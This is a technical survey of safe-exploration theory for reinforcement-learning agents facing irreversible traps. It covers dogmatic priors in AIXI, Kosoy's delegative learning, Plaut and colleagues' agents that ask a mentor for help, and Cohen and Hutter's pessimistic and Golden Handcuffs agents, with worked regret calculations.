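The best-known agent that may stop exploring is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced and that no computer can run exactly. It starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent can give up exploring. In their example, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming, and most of the remaining probability to early steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the action still pays 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455,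 so the agent stops trying. If the second action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could have earned from then on, although the environment contains no trap.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can prevent exploration altogether. They take an ordinary prior $\xi$ over all computable environments and any computable policy $\pi$, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$ but pays 0 forever once it deviates. The new prior, before rescaling, is

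$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects 0.02 per step from one arm of a bandit never tries the other, even if the other pays 0.9. Leike and Hutter call a prior that causes this a dogmatic prior.

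An action that is best under one agent's prior can also look terrible under another's. For any AIXI agent, Leike and Hutter construct a second prior that puts almost all its weight on an environment where the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Both priors give positive probability to every computable environment. If two agents with such priors faced Kosoy's choice, each could be almost certain, without any evidence, that the other was about to enter the trap.

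The choice of prior matters much less when an agent only predicts. For deterministic sequences, changing the universal machine behind the prior changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by only a constant. An agent that acts also decides which data it will see, so an early bias can prevent it from ever collecting evidence against it. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that Bayesian agents can miss the optimum even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive prior weight. Leike and Hutter mention that the Bayesian policy does become optimal in ergodic MDPs if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit.

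More exploration does not solve the problem when there are traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a component such as Thompson sampling to AIXI so that it becomes asymptotically optimal, but the agent then has to try everything. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it already considers them very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

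### Doing the best by one's prior

A Bayesian can reply that the agent should choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, and accept that this choice may turn out to be wrong, rather than aim for low regret in every environment. Such a policy exists under mild conditions. Cohen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. Given their theorem, they find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

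The workshop shows what such an agent does. Suppose nobody can repair a broken machine, and a worn one is again either sturdy or fragile, with a 0.5 probability of breaking on each step of use if it is fragile. Over a million steps, the approximate regret is:

| Policy | Sturdy machine | Fragile machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair a worn machine | 91,000 | 0 |
| Keep running it | 0 | 909,000 |

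The Bayesian agent repairs the machine if it thinks the probability that the machine is fragile is above 1/11, and otherwise runs it. An agent that starts at 50% repairs it every time and never finds out whether this was necessary. One that starts at 5% runs it and loses almost everything if the machine is fragile. By coincidence, both have an expected regret of about 45,000 under their own priors.

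Each agent chooses optimally given its beliefs, but its expected regret still grows in proportion to $T$. The Bayesian approach therefore does not guarantee that the average loss goes to zero, and any assurance it provides about the real environment depends on the prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A designer who wants a safe agent therefore has to put the relevant knowledge into the prior, but may not know where the traps are either.

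Kosoy concludes that overcoming the problem requires prior knowledge about the environment, which can come from a formal specification or from a person who takes part in the learning. Plaut and colleagues similarly divide existing approaches into those that assume every error is recoverable, those that give the agent enough knowledge to avoid disaster, and those that let it ask for help. In Kosoy's example, one reliable answer before the first step would reduce the worst-case regret from $T/2$ to zero.

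## Asking a mentor for help to avoid traps

In Kosoy's example with two environments, the agent knows what to ask and when, but in most environments it knows neither. An agent that asks on every step can do no better than its mentor and never becomes independent, while an agent that asks too rarely may enter a trap. Kosoy and Plaut et al. both prove that an agent can ask on a vanishing share of steps and still have its average loss go to zero, under different assumptions about the mentor and about what the agent knows beforehand.

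### Delegating an action

Kosoy calls the setting delegative reinforcement learning. Besides its ordinary actions, the agent has a delegation action. When it delegates, the mentor takes an ordinary action in its place, and the agent observes both that action and the next state. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that reduces the long-run value still attainable, so it never enters a trap.
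- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed $p$.

A mentor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. If no action is dangerous, a mentor that picks at random among four actions meets them for any $p$ below 1/4. Kosoy points out that an agent that always delegated to such a mentor would have high regret, so the agent has to learn something for itself.

The agent knows the reward function and starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities and also how the mentor behaves. The algorithm is posterior sampling, with a new draw at the start of each interval of $m$ steps and two additions:

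- Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action itself. Otherwise it delegates.
- It updates its beliefs using the mentor's choices as well as the new states, and it discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The check works because the mentor never enters a trap. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the real mentor might take any action that passes, so the action is safe.

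Suppose again that nobody can repair a broken machine in the workshop, and that the agent has two hypotheses about a worn one:

| Hypothesis | Running a worn machine | Mentor's choice for a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | Never breaks it | Runs it with probability 0.2, otherwise repairs it |
| Fragile | Breaks it with probability 0.5 | Always repairs it |

If the agent draws "fragile", it plans to repair the machine. The mentor might do that under either hypothesis, so the agent does it without asking. If it draws "sturdy", it plans to run the machine, which the mentor would never do if the machine were fragile, so it delegates to the mentor.

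If the machine is sturdy, the mentor runs it after five delegations on average. The agent then knows it is sturdy and runs it on every step. If the machine is fragile, the mentor repairs it every time, and each repair multiplies the odds of "sturdy" by 0.8. With $\eta = 0.001$, the agent discards the "sturdy" hypothesis after 31 delegations, without ever running a worn machine.

The agent can also discard the true hypothesis. If the machine is sturdy, there is a 0.1% chance that the mentor repairs it 31 times in a row, in which case the agent repairs it forever and loses about 9% of the reward. In other environments, the same kind of error could send the agent into a trap. Kosoy accepts this risk and limits the probability of such an error to order $\eta N$.

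### How many delegations the agent needs

Each delegation gives the agent information. It delegates because the mentor would take the desired action with probability above $p$ under one hypothesis and never under another, and each hypothesis has probability at least $\eta$. Watching the mentor therefore helps the agent tell the two hypotheses apart. Kosoy proves that the agent gains information of at least order $\eta p$ each time. Its initial uncertainty about which hypothesis is true is only $\ln N$, so it delegates at most about $\ln N / (\eta p)$ times on average.

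The average regret over the hypotheses, on the scale from 0 to 1, is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar{t}}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\, m \ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{(1-\gamma)\, m \ln N}{\eta^2}\left( \frac{1}{p} + A \right).$$

The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second covers the recoverable mistakes that remain at the end of each interval, where $\bar{t}$ is the loss from such a mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. The third is the loss from following policies that suit the wrong hypothesis, and the fourth is the loss from delegating. A lower threshold $\eta$ makes the agent safer but also makes it delegate more often. The best compromise is to lower $\eta$ in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and lengthen the intervals in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, so that all four terms are of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The designer has to choose both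 settings in advance for a particular $\gamma$.

Multiplying by $N$ gives a bound for every single hypothesis, which is Kosoy's Corollary 1:

$$\text{Regret}(\gamma) < C \left( N^6 \ln N \left( \frac{1}{p} + A \right) (\bar{t} + 1)(1-\gamma) \right)^{1/4}.$$

With high probability, the agent delegates on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times. Over an effective life of $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, it therefore loses about $T^{3/4}$ in total reward and delegates about $T^{1/4}$ times.

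The bound is informative only when the agent's effective life is very long. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $p = 0.1$, $\bar{t} + 1 = 10$ and the unknown constant $C$ set to 1, the bound is $134\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. This is below the largest possible regret of 1 only if $1-\gamma$ is below about 3 in a billion, which means an effective life of over 300 million steps. For a regret of 0.1, the agent needs an effective life of about 3.2 trillion steps. With probability at least 0.8, it then delegates no more than about 5.7 million times, or fewer than twice per million steps.

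Much of the waiting time comes from requiring a bound that holds for every hypothesis. The bound on regret averaged over the hypotheses is 10 times smaller and, because of the fourth root, becomes informative 10,000 times sooner, after about 32,000 steps.

The number of hypotheses is the greater obstacle. If the agent is unsure about ten transition probabilities and considers just two values for each, it has 1,024 hypotheses. With the other numbers unchanged, Corollary 1 is vacuous for any effective life shorter than about $10^{21}$ steps.

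### Why the agent can do better than its mentor

In the sturdy workshop, the mentor usually repairs a machine that doesn't need it and earns an average of about 0.91 per step. The agent ends up earning 1 per step because it knows the rewards and can work out the best policy for each hypothesis, so it uses the mentor's choices only as evidence about what is safe and which hypothesis is true.

The second condition on the mentor makes this possible. If the mentor never ran a worn machine, even a sturdy one, it would behave the same under both hypotheses. The agent could not tell whether the mentor was overcautious or had a good reason, so it would never run the machine either.

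### States that never repeat

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses about a finite set of states, but a self-driving car or a surgical robot never sees exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore asked, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help*, whether an agent could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear in an environment with traps and no resets. They first solved a smaller problem, in which the agent only has to avoid catastrophe.

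In this problem, $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe on step $t$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Its probability of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. An agent with a 1% risk on each of 1,000 steps is 99% safe on average but has only about a 0.004% chance of surviving them all. The agent must therefore limit its total risk, not just its average risk per step.

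It never observes $\mu_t$, since in reality people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new state, the agent needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for all states $s$ and $s'$

$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

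Both terms on the left measure safety in the same state $s$. The first is for the mentor's action in $s$, and the second is for the action the mentor would take in another state $s'$. If the two states are close, the second action must be almost as safe in $s$ as the first.

Suppose a machine's wear ranges from 0 to 1, and the mentor runs it up to 0.6 and repairs it above that. Running it is safe up to 0.6, but beyond that the probability of an irreparable breakdown rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 of wear. Local generalization holds with $L = 1$. If the agent follows the mentor's answer for a wear of 0.58 when the wear is actually 0.63, it runs the machine with a 3% risk of breaking it. This is within the 5% that the assumption allows for a difference of 0.05 in wear.

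A sudden danger, such as a cliff, is compatible with this assumption if the mentor stays well back from it. Suppose the mentor stops walking forward 2 metres before an edge where the next step would be fatal. Every state where it answers "forward" is then at least 2 metres from the edge, so $L = 1/2$ is enough. $L$ has to be very large if the mentor walks right up to the edge.

Plaut and colleagues note that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even with a simple mentor. With a complicated mentor, it can be impossible even if local generalization holds. The proof in the 2024 paper divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so an agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of only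 1 in 40,000. The mentor survives with certainty, but an agent that asks 1,000 times knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it survives with a probability of about 1 in 77,000.

The theorems therefore require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. The class of rules that call for repair above some level of wear has $d = 1$. A class that allows any combination of choices across 10,000 sections has $d = 10{,}000$.

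### When the agent asks

The agent learns to predict the mentor's action from earlier answers. On each step, it looks for a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one in which the mentor has already recommended the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it treats the state as unfamiliar, asks the mentor, and takes the recommended action. To improve its predictions, it also asks on a small random share of all steps.

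In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, suppose the wear is 0.63 and the agent predicts "run". If the mentor has recommended running at a wear of 0.59, the agent runs the machine. If the nearest wear at which the mentor recommended running is 0.5, the agent asks the mentor.

The proof of the guarantee uses three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

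The first reduction starts from an agent that sees the mentor's action after every step and only has to predict it. Because the mentor's policy is in the known class, such an agent makes at most about $d \ln T + 1/\sigma$ errors in $T$ steps. The number $\sigma$ limits how predictable the next state can be: no set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. If the agent instead sees the answer on only $k$ randomly chosen steps, each error it makes on those steps represents about $T/k$ errors overall. The number of errors is then of order

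$$\frac{T}{k} \left( d \ln k + \frac{1}{\sigma} \right).$$

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. A wrong prediction now adds risk only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby state, and local generalization limits that added risk to at most $L\varepsilon$. The total risk beyond the mentor's is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of errors.

For an $n$-dimensional state space, Plaut and colleagues choose $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The number of errors grows as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster, so the total risk falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table shows this for $n = L = 1$, without constants and logarithms.

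| Steps in the run | Distance $\varepsilon$ | Wrong predictions | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 billion |

Risk accumulates during any single run, but the total risk is lower for longer runs because the agent knows the run's length in advance and acts more cautiously from the first step.

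The agent must therefore know $T$. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks, which restart an algorithm with a longer horizon each time, remove this requirement, but that cannot be true for the total risk when the mentor is optimal. An agent that does not know $T$ takes the same early risks whatever $T$ is, so its total risk cannot go to zero as $T$ grows unless those early risks are exactly zero.

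Most of the questions come from the random sample. In a run of 100 million steps, the agent asks roughly a million random questions and only 10,000 or so about unfamiliar states. Questions about unfamiliar states are limited because the states that triggered a question and got the same answer must mostly be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and only so many fit into the region the agent visits. If that region keeps growing, so does the number of questions. In one dimension, the region's width must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ for the bound to remain sublinear.

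### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The third reduction extends the guarantee to reward in an MDP without resets. Plaut and colleagues published this result in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and it answers the question from the 2024 paper under their assumptions. Regret is now the mentor's expected reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and run separately for $T$ steps. They split it into two parts:

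- State-based regret is the reward the mentor earns in its own run, minus the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- Action-based regret is the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus the reward the agent earns there.

In Kosoy's example with two environments, if the mentor chooses well and the agent chooses badly, the agent's regret is $T$. Of this, $T - 1$ is state-based, because even the mentor could not earn anything once in the trap.

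Action-based regret is at most the number of wrong predictions, which is small. Because "catastrophe" can be defined freely, the proof limits state-based regret by taking any set of states and letting $\mu_t$ be the probability that the next state is in that set. The agent never observes $\mu_t$ and would behave the same way whatever it was, so the limit on total risk, $R$, holds for every such set at once. The probability of being in any given set of states at any given time is therefore at most $R$ lower for the agent than for the mentor. This means the agent loses at most $R$ per step from being in worse states, or $TR$ over $T$ steps. With $R = 0.01$ and 100 million steps, that is at most a million units of reward.

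Multiplying the total risk by $T$ gives Theorem 10. Both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where the regret bound also contains the factor $L(d \ln T + 1/\sigma)$. The exponent is 3/4 in one dimension and 21/22 in ten. The average loss shrinks only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the table shows how long it takes to fall to 0.1. The last column includes the factor $\ln T$ for $L = d = 1$ but still leaves out $1/\sigma$ and the constants.

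| Dimensions | Regret rate | Steps, without the logarithm | Steps, with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | $10^4$ | $2 \times 10^9$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | $10^6$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{71}$ |

At a billion steps per second, $10^{22}$ steps take over 300,000 years, and the agent would still be asking the mentor for help about a tenth of the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large, which they attribute to the number of questions needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce that number considerably. Ortner and Ryabko's bound for smooth environments without traps has the same exponent, so allowing traps does not worsen this rate if a mentor is available.

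### Stricter assumptions for the reward result

To obtain the reward guarantee, Plaut and colleagues apply local generalization to the transition probabilities. The mentor's answer for a nearby state must lead to almost the same distribution over next states as the mentor's answer for the current one. This is a much stronger condition than similar safety. Suppose the mentor runs a machine at a wear of 0.59 and repairs it at 0.61. At 0.61, running the machine leaves it worn, while repairing it makes it new. The two distributions differ by 1, the largest possible difference, so $L$ must be at least $1/0.02 = 50$. If wear can take any value, no finite $L$ is enough.

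Their answer to a similar difficulty is to describe the states differently. In their example, the risk of cancer might rise abruptly once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. A good description would then place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart, because their risks differ sharply. The agent only needs to be able to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant earlier one, and does not need the description itself or the value of $L$. For the worn machine, however, the distances would have to reflect where the mentor's advice changes, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

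The limit on predictability also restricts deterministic environments. The next state has probability 1 at each step, so at most $1/\sigma$ different states can occur. If infinitely many can occur, $\sigma$ is zero, and the theorem then requires a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the agent's errors even when an opponent picks the states. The class of rules that repair above some level of wear does not have finite Littlestone dimension if wear can take any value from 0 to 1.

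### How the results compare

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) studies a third form of help, in which the agent can request roll-outs, or sample runs that begin in its current state. According to the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound in the 2019 paper depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of roll-outs are linear. In the table, $T$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Kosoy's case.

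| | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| Help | Actions from a mentor that avoids traps and is sometimes optimal | Roll-outs from the current state | Actions from a mentor of any quality, with a policy in a known class |
| Benchmark | Best policy | Best policy | The mentor |
| Regret | $T^{3/4}$ | Linear in the worst case | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
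| Requests for help | $T^{1/4}$ | Linear in the worst case | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Computation | Bayesian update over all $N$ hypotheses | No Bayesian update | Weights for up to $(41T)^d$ policies |

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent matches the mentor, because the agent does not use rewards. It learns what the mentor does and cannot tell whether another action would earn more reward. If the mentor always repairs a sturdy machine, the agent does too. In return, the theorem does not require the mentor to be safe or ever optimal. If the mentor is likely to enter a trap, the agent may enter it too and still have low regret.

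They criticise Kosoy's method because computing a Bayesian posterior is intractable without strong assumptions, such as a short list of hypotheses. But their own algorithm also needs a lot of computation. With $d = 2$ and a million steps, it may have to keep weights for 1.7 quadrillion policies, and they say it is not ready for practical use. They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound as Kosoy states it depends on the number of hypotheses, and the number of states does not appear in it.

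### Errors in detecting unfamiliar states

The guarantee assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. Suppose it fails to recognise one in 1,000 of the unfamiliar states in which its prediction is wrong, and that each failure is catastrophic. If all the wrong predictions occur in unfamiliar states, a run of 100 million steps has about 100 of them. The failures then add about 0.1 to the total risk, ten times the 0.01 that the theorem allows. A run of a trillion steps has about 1,000 wrong predictions, so the expected number of catastrophes is about one. With a fixed rate of detection errors, longer runs become more dangerous instead of safer.

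Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. They argue that recognising an unfamiliar state is easier than building a complete description in which similar states are close together. They leave a more realistic model of detection to future work.

### A mentor who makes mistakes or is not there

Kosoy's agent is very sensitive to errors by the mentor. Suppose the machine is fragile and the mentor absent-mindedly runs it once when it is worn. Even if the machine survives, the agent concludes that it is not fragile, because it assumes the mentor would never run a fragile machine when it is worn. From then on, the agent runs the worn machine itself and breaks it after two steps on average. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the mentor never makes such an error.

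In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor can have a bad policy but must always give the same answer in the same state, which a tired surgeon does not do. In a run of 100 million steps, the agent copies the mentor in about 10,000 unfamiliar states. If one answer in 100,000 is a fatal mistake, copying the mentor adds 0.1 to the risk, again ten times what the theorem allows.

The mentor must also be available at every step, because the agent cannot predict when it will meet an unfamiliar state, and it needs the answer before it acts. A car that makes ten decisions per second completes 100 million steps in 116 days. Even at the rate for one dimension, it would ask its backup driver for help every ten seconds on average.

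Plaut and colleagues reply that their approach suits work in which people already supervise machines, such as robotic surgery, where a doctor can take over in difficult cases. They accept that a mentor may not always be available and would like to study agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning. The agent in their present model cannot do this because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

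## Pessimistic agents in unrestricted environments

The guarantees for agents with a mentor in an MDP assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Many environments violate this assumption. For example, a machine may fail on its 1,000th run even if it looks fine. An agent that does not rely on the Markov property must base each choice on its whole history $h_{<t}$, the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. This history grows at every step, so the agent is never in the same situation twice.

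AIXI, the Bayesian agent whose prior covers all computable environments, is the standard theoretical agent for this setting. It gives environment $\nu$ a prior weight of $w_\nu = 2^{-|\nu|}$, where $|\nu|$ is the length of its description in bits, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts out 1,024 times less likely. AIXI predicts well because its squared errors about the next observation add up to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ on average, where $\mu$ is the true environment. For a 100-bit environment, that is about 69 over an unlimited run. However, this bound covers only the actions AIXI takes, so it can remain wrong forever about the others, including those that lead into a trap.

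### Why a pessimistic agent needs someone else to explore

An optimistic agent adds its uncertainty to an option's estimated value, and a pessimistic agent subtracts it. In the earlier bandit with a million steps, suppose one arm has averaged 0.5 over 10,000 pulls and another 0.6 over 100. Their upper limits are about 0.55 and 1.13, so UCB1 pulls the second arm and soon finds out how good it is. Their lower limits are about 0.45 and 0.07, so a pessimistic agent pulls the first arm. It therefore learns nothing about the second arm and keeps avoiding it, even if that arm is better.

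An optimistic agent thus corrects its errors by acting on them, which is dangerous when an error can be fatal. A pessimistic agent avoids this danger but doesn't correct its errors this way, so it needs another source of exploration. Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, and in the same paper they proposed Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor act. Mentee is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance.

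### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with explicit pessimism. Their agent ranks environments by their current probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among this set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$:

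$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

where $V$ is the discounted value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The idea comes from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which uses a maximum over environments instead of the minimum.

Suppose nobody can repair a broken machine in the workshop, and the agent is 95% sure that its worn machine is sturdy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always running the machine is worth 1 if it is sturdy and 0.02 if it is fragile, while repairing it whenever it is worn is worth about 0.90 in both cases. An agent that maximizes expected reward runs the machine. So does a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.9$, because it considers only the sturdy case. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.99$ considers both cases, so it repairs the machine.

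The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculating what that mentor would earn there. It asks the mentor when this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If it draws a sturdy machine and a mentor who always runs it, the mentor would earn 1 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.90, so the agent asks with a probability of about 5%. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

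Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive prior probability. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time.

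These results hold only in the limit, so a designer cannot tell from them whether the agent needs a thousand steps or $10^{100}$. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they point out that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event $E$, let $\mu_E$ be an imaginary environment that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and pays nothing afterwards. No observation made before $E$ can count against $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the environments the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

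$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

provided a program can recognize $E$ within certain limits on time and memory. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% assurance requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period under the mentor's control, which would raise the weight of the true environment before the agent starts to act.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

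The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen published in April 2026, achieves a similar effect without calculating a worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ on every step from now on, its expected value is at most $1 - p(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2% lowers this bound to about $-1$.

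At $-1$ or below, the agent hands control to a mentor. Otherwise, like AIXI, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent that has long received good rewards therefore becomes wary of new plans, because even a small chance of the imagined punishment outweighs anything it could gain.

To explore, the agent lets mentors act in runs that start at random. At step $t$, if no run is in progress, it starts one with probability $t^{-1/3}$, picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. If the probability were $t^{-a}$, the mentors would act for about $T^{1-a}$ steps, ignoring logarithms, and the agent's squared errors about their value would add up to about $T^{2a}$. Choosing $a = 1/3$ balances the two, making both about $T^{2/3}$.

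### What the capability theorem bounds

Let $V_\mu^\tau(h_{<t})$ be the true value of following mentor $\tau$ from the agent's current history. The gap $g_t$ is the value of the best available mentor minus the agent's own value, or zero if the agent's value is higher. "Available" means that the agent picks this mentor for a random run with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Write $m$ for the effective life $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $b$ for $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. If real rewards are never negative, the theorem gives

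$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2\right] \le T^{2/3}\left( \frac{m \ln T}{4} + 6(L+1)^2 + \frac{4b(L+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \right) + 12m^2(L+1)^2\,T^{1/3} + 8bm^3L(L+1)^2.$$

Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as sublinear regret against the best mentor. The bound is on the squared gaps, which are smaller than the gaps themselves, so a gap of 0.1 counts as 0.01. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gaps add up to at most order $T^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln T}$, so the average gap still goes to zero.

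Each gap is at most 1, so the gaps over $T$ steps sum to at most $T$, and the bound adds no information until it falls below $T$. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$, a single mentor and a 100-bit environment, that takes about $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ steps, or 700 million years at a billion steps per second. The number of steps required grows roughly as $L^6$.

One inequality in the proof is too strong because it applies the bound $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ to errors about the agent's entire future, when the bound holds only for next-step predictions. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the true environment and to one that behaves identically for 1,000 steps and then differs. Its next-step predictions are perfect for those 1,000 steps, but its error about the whole future is 1/2 at each of them. The squared errors add up to 250, while the proof allows only $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Multiplying the term that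 contains $\varepsilon$ by $1/(1-\gamma)$ repairs the inequality, since discounting limits how much the distant future affects the values. The rate in $T$ stays the same, but the waiting time in the example becomes a million times longer.

The theorem measures every gap on the agent's own history, so like other forms of regret on the agent's own states, it does not count the lasting loss from a trap. In Kosoy's example with two environments, a wrong first action adds at most 1 to the sum. Discounting also shrinks distant losses. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has only 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one.

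The theorem therefore protects against traps only as far as the mentors are safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent starts roughly a million random runs in its first billion steps. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap on each run, the mentor will probably have entered one by then, and the bound would still hold.

### The cost of mentoring

The first part of the bound, $T^{2/3}\ln T/(4(1-\gamma))$, limits the expected number of steps spent in random mentor runs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $25\,T^{2/3}\ln T$, which exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about 100 million. The bound is loose early on because it counts overlapping runs, although the agent's runs never overlap. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the mentors' actual share at that point, based on the length of a run and the average wait between runs.

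| Steps $T$ | Bound, as a share of $T$ | Length of a run | Average wait for the next run | Mentors' share at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 345% | 230 | 100 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 52% | 345 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 6.9% | 461 | 10,000 | 4.4% |

After a billion steps, or about three years at ten decisions per second, the mentors would still be making a quarter of the decisions. Mentors also take over when the expected value falls to $-1$, which happens on at most $L\ln(1/w_\mu)/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, however long the run. For the 100-bit environment with $L = 1{,}000$, that is about 7 million steps.

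### Which harms the safety result covers

Suppose the agent controls the workshop by computer, and nobody has ever switched off the machine's overheating alarm. A short program can check the record of commands for this event. The agent's prior therefore assigns noticeable weight to an environment that behaves normally until somebody switches off the alarm, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. Nothing the agent has seen is evidence against this environment. If $L$ is large enough, the agent will not be the first to switch off the alarm, even if it has good reason to expect more reward from doing so.

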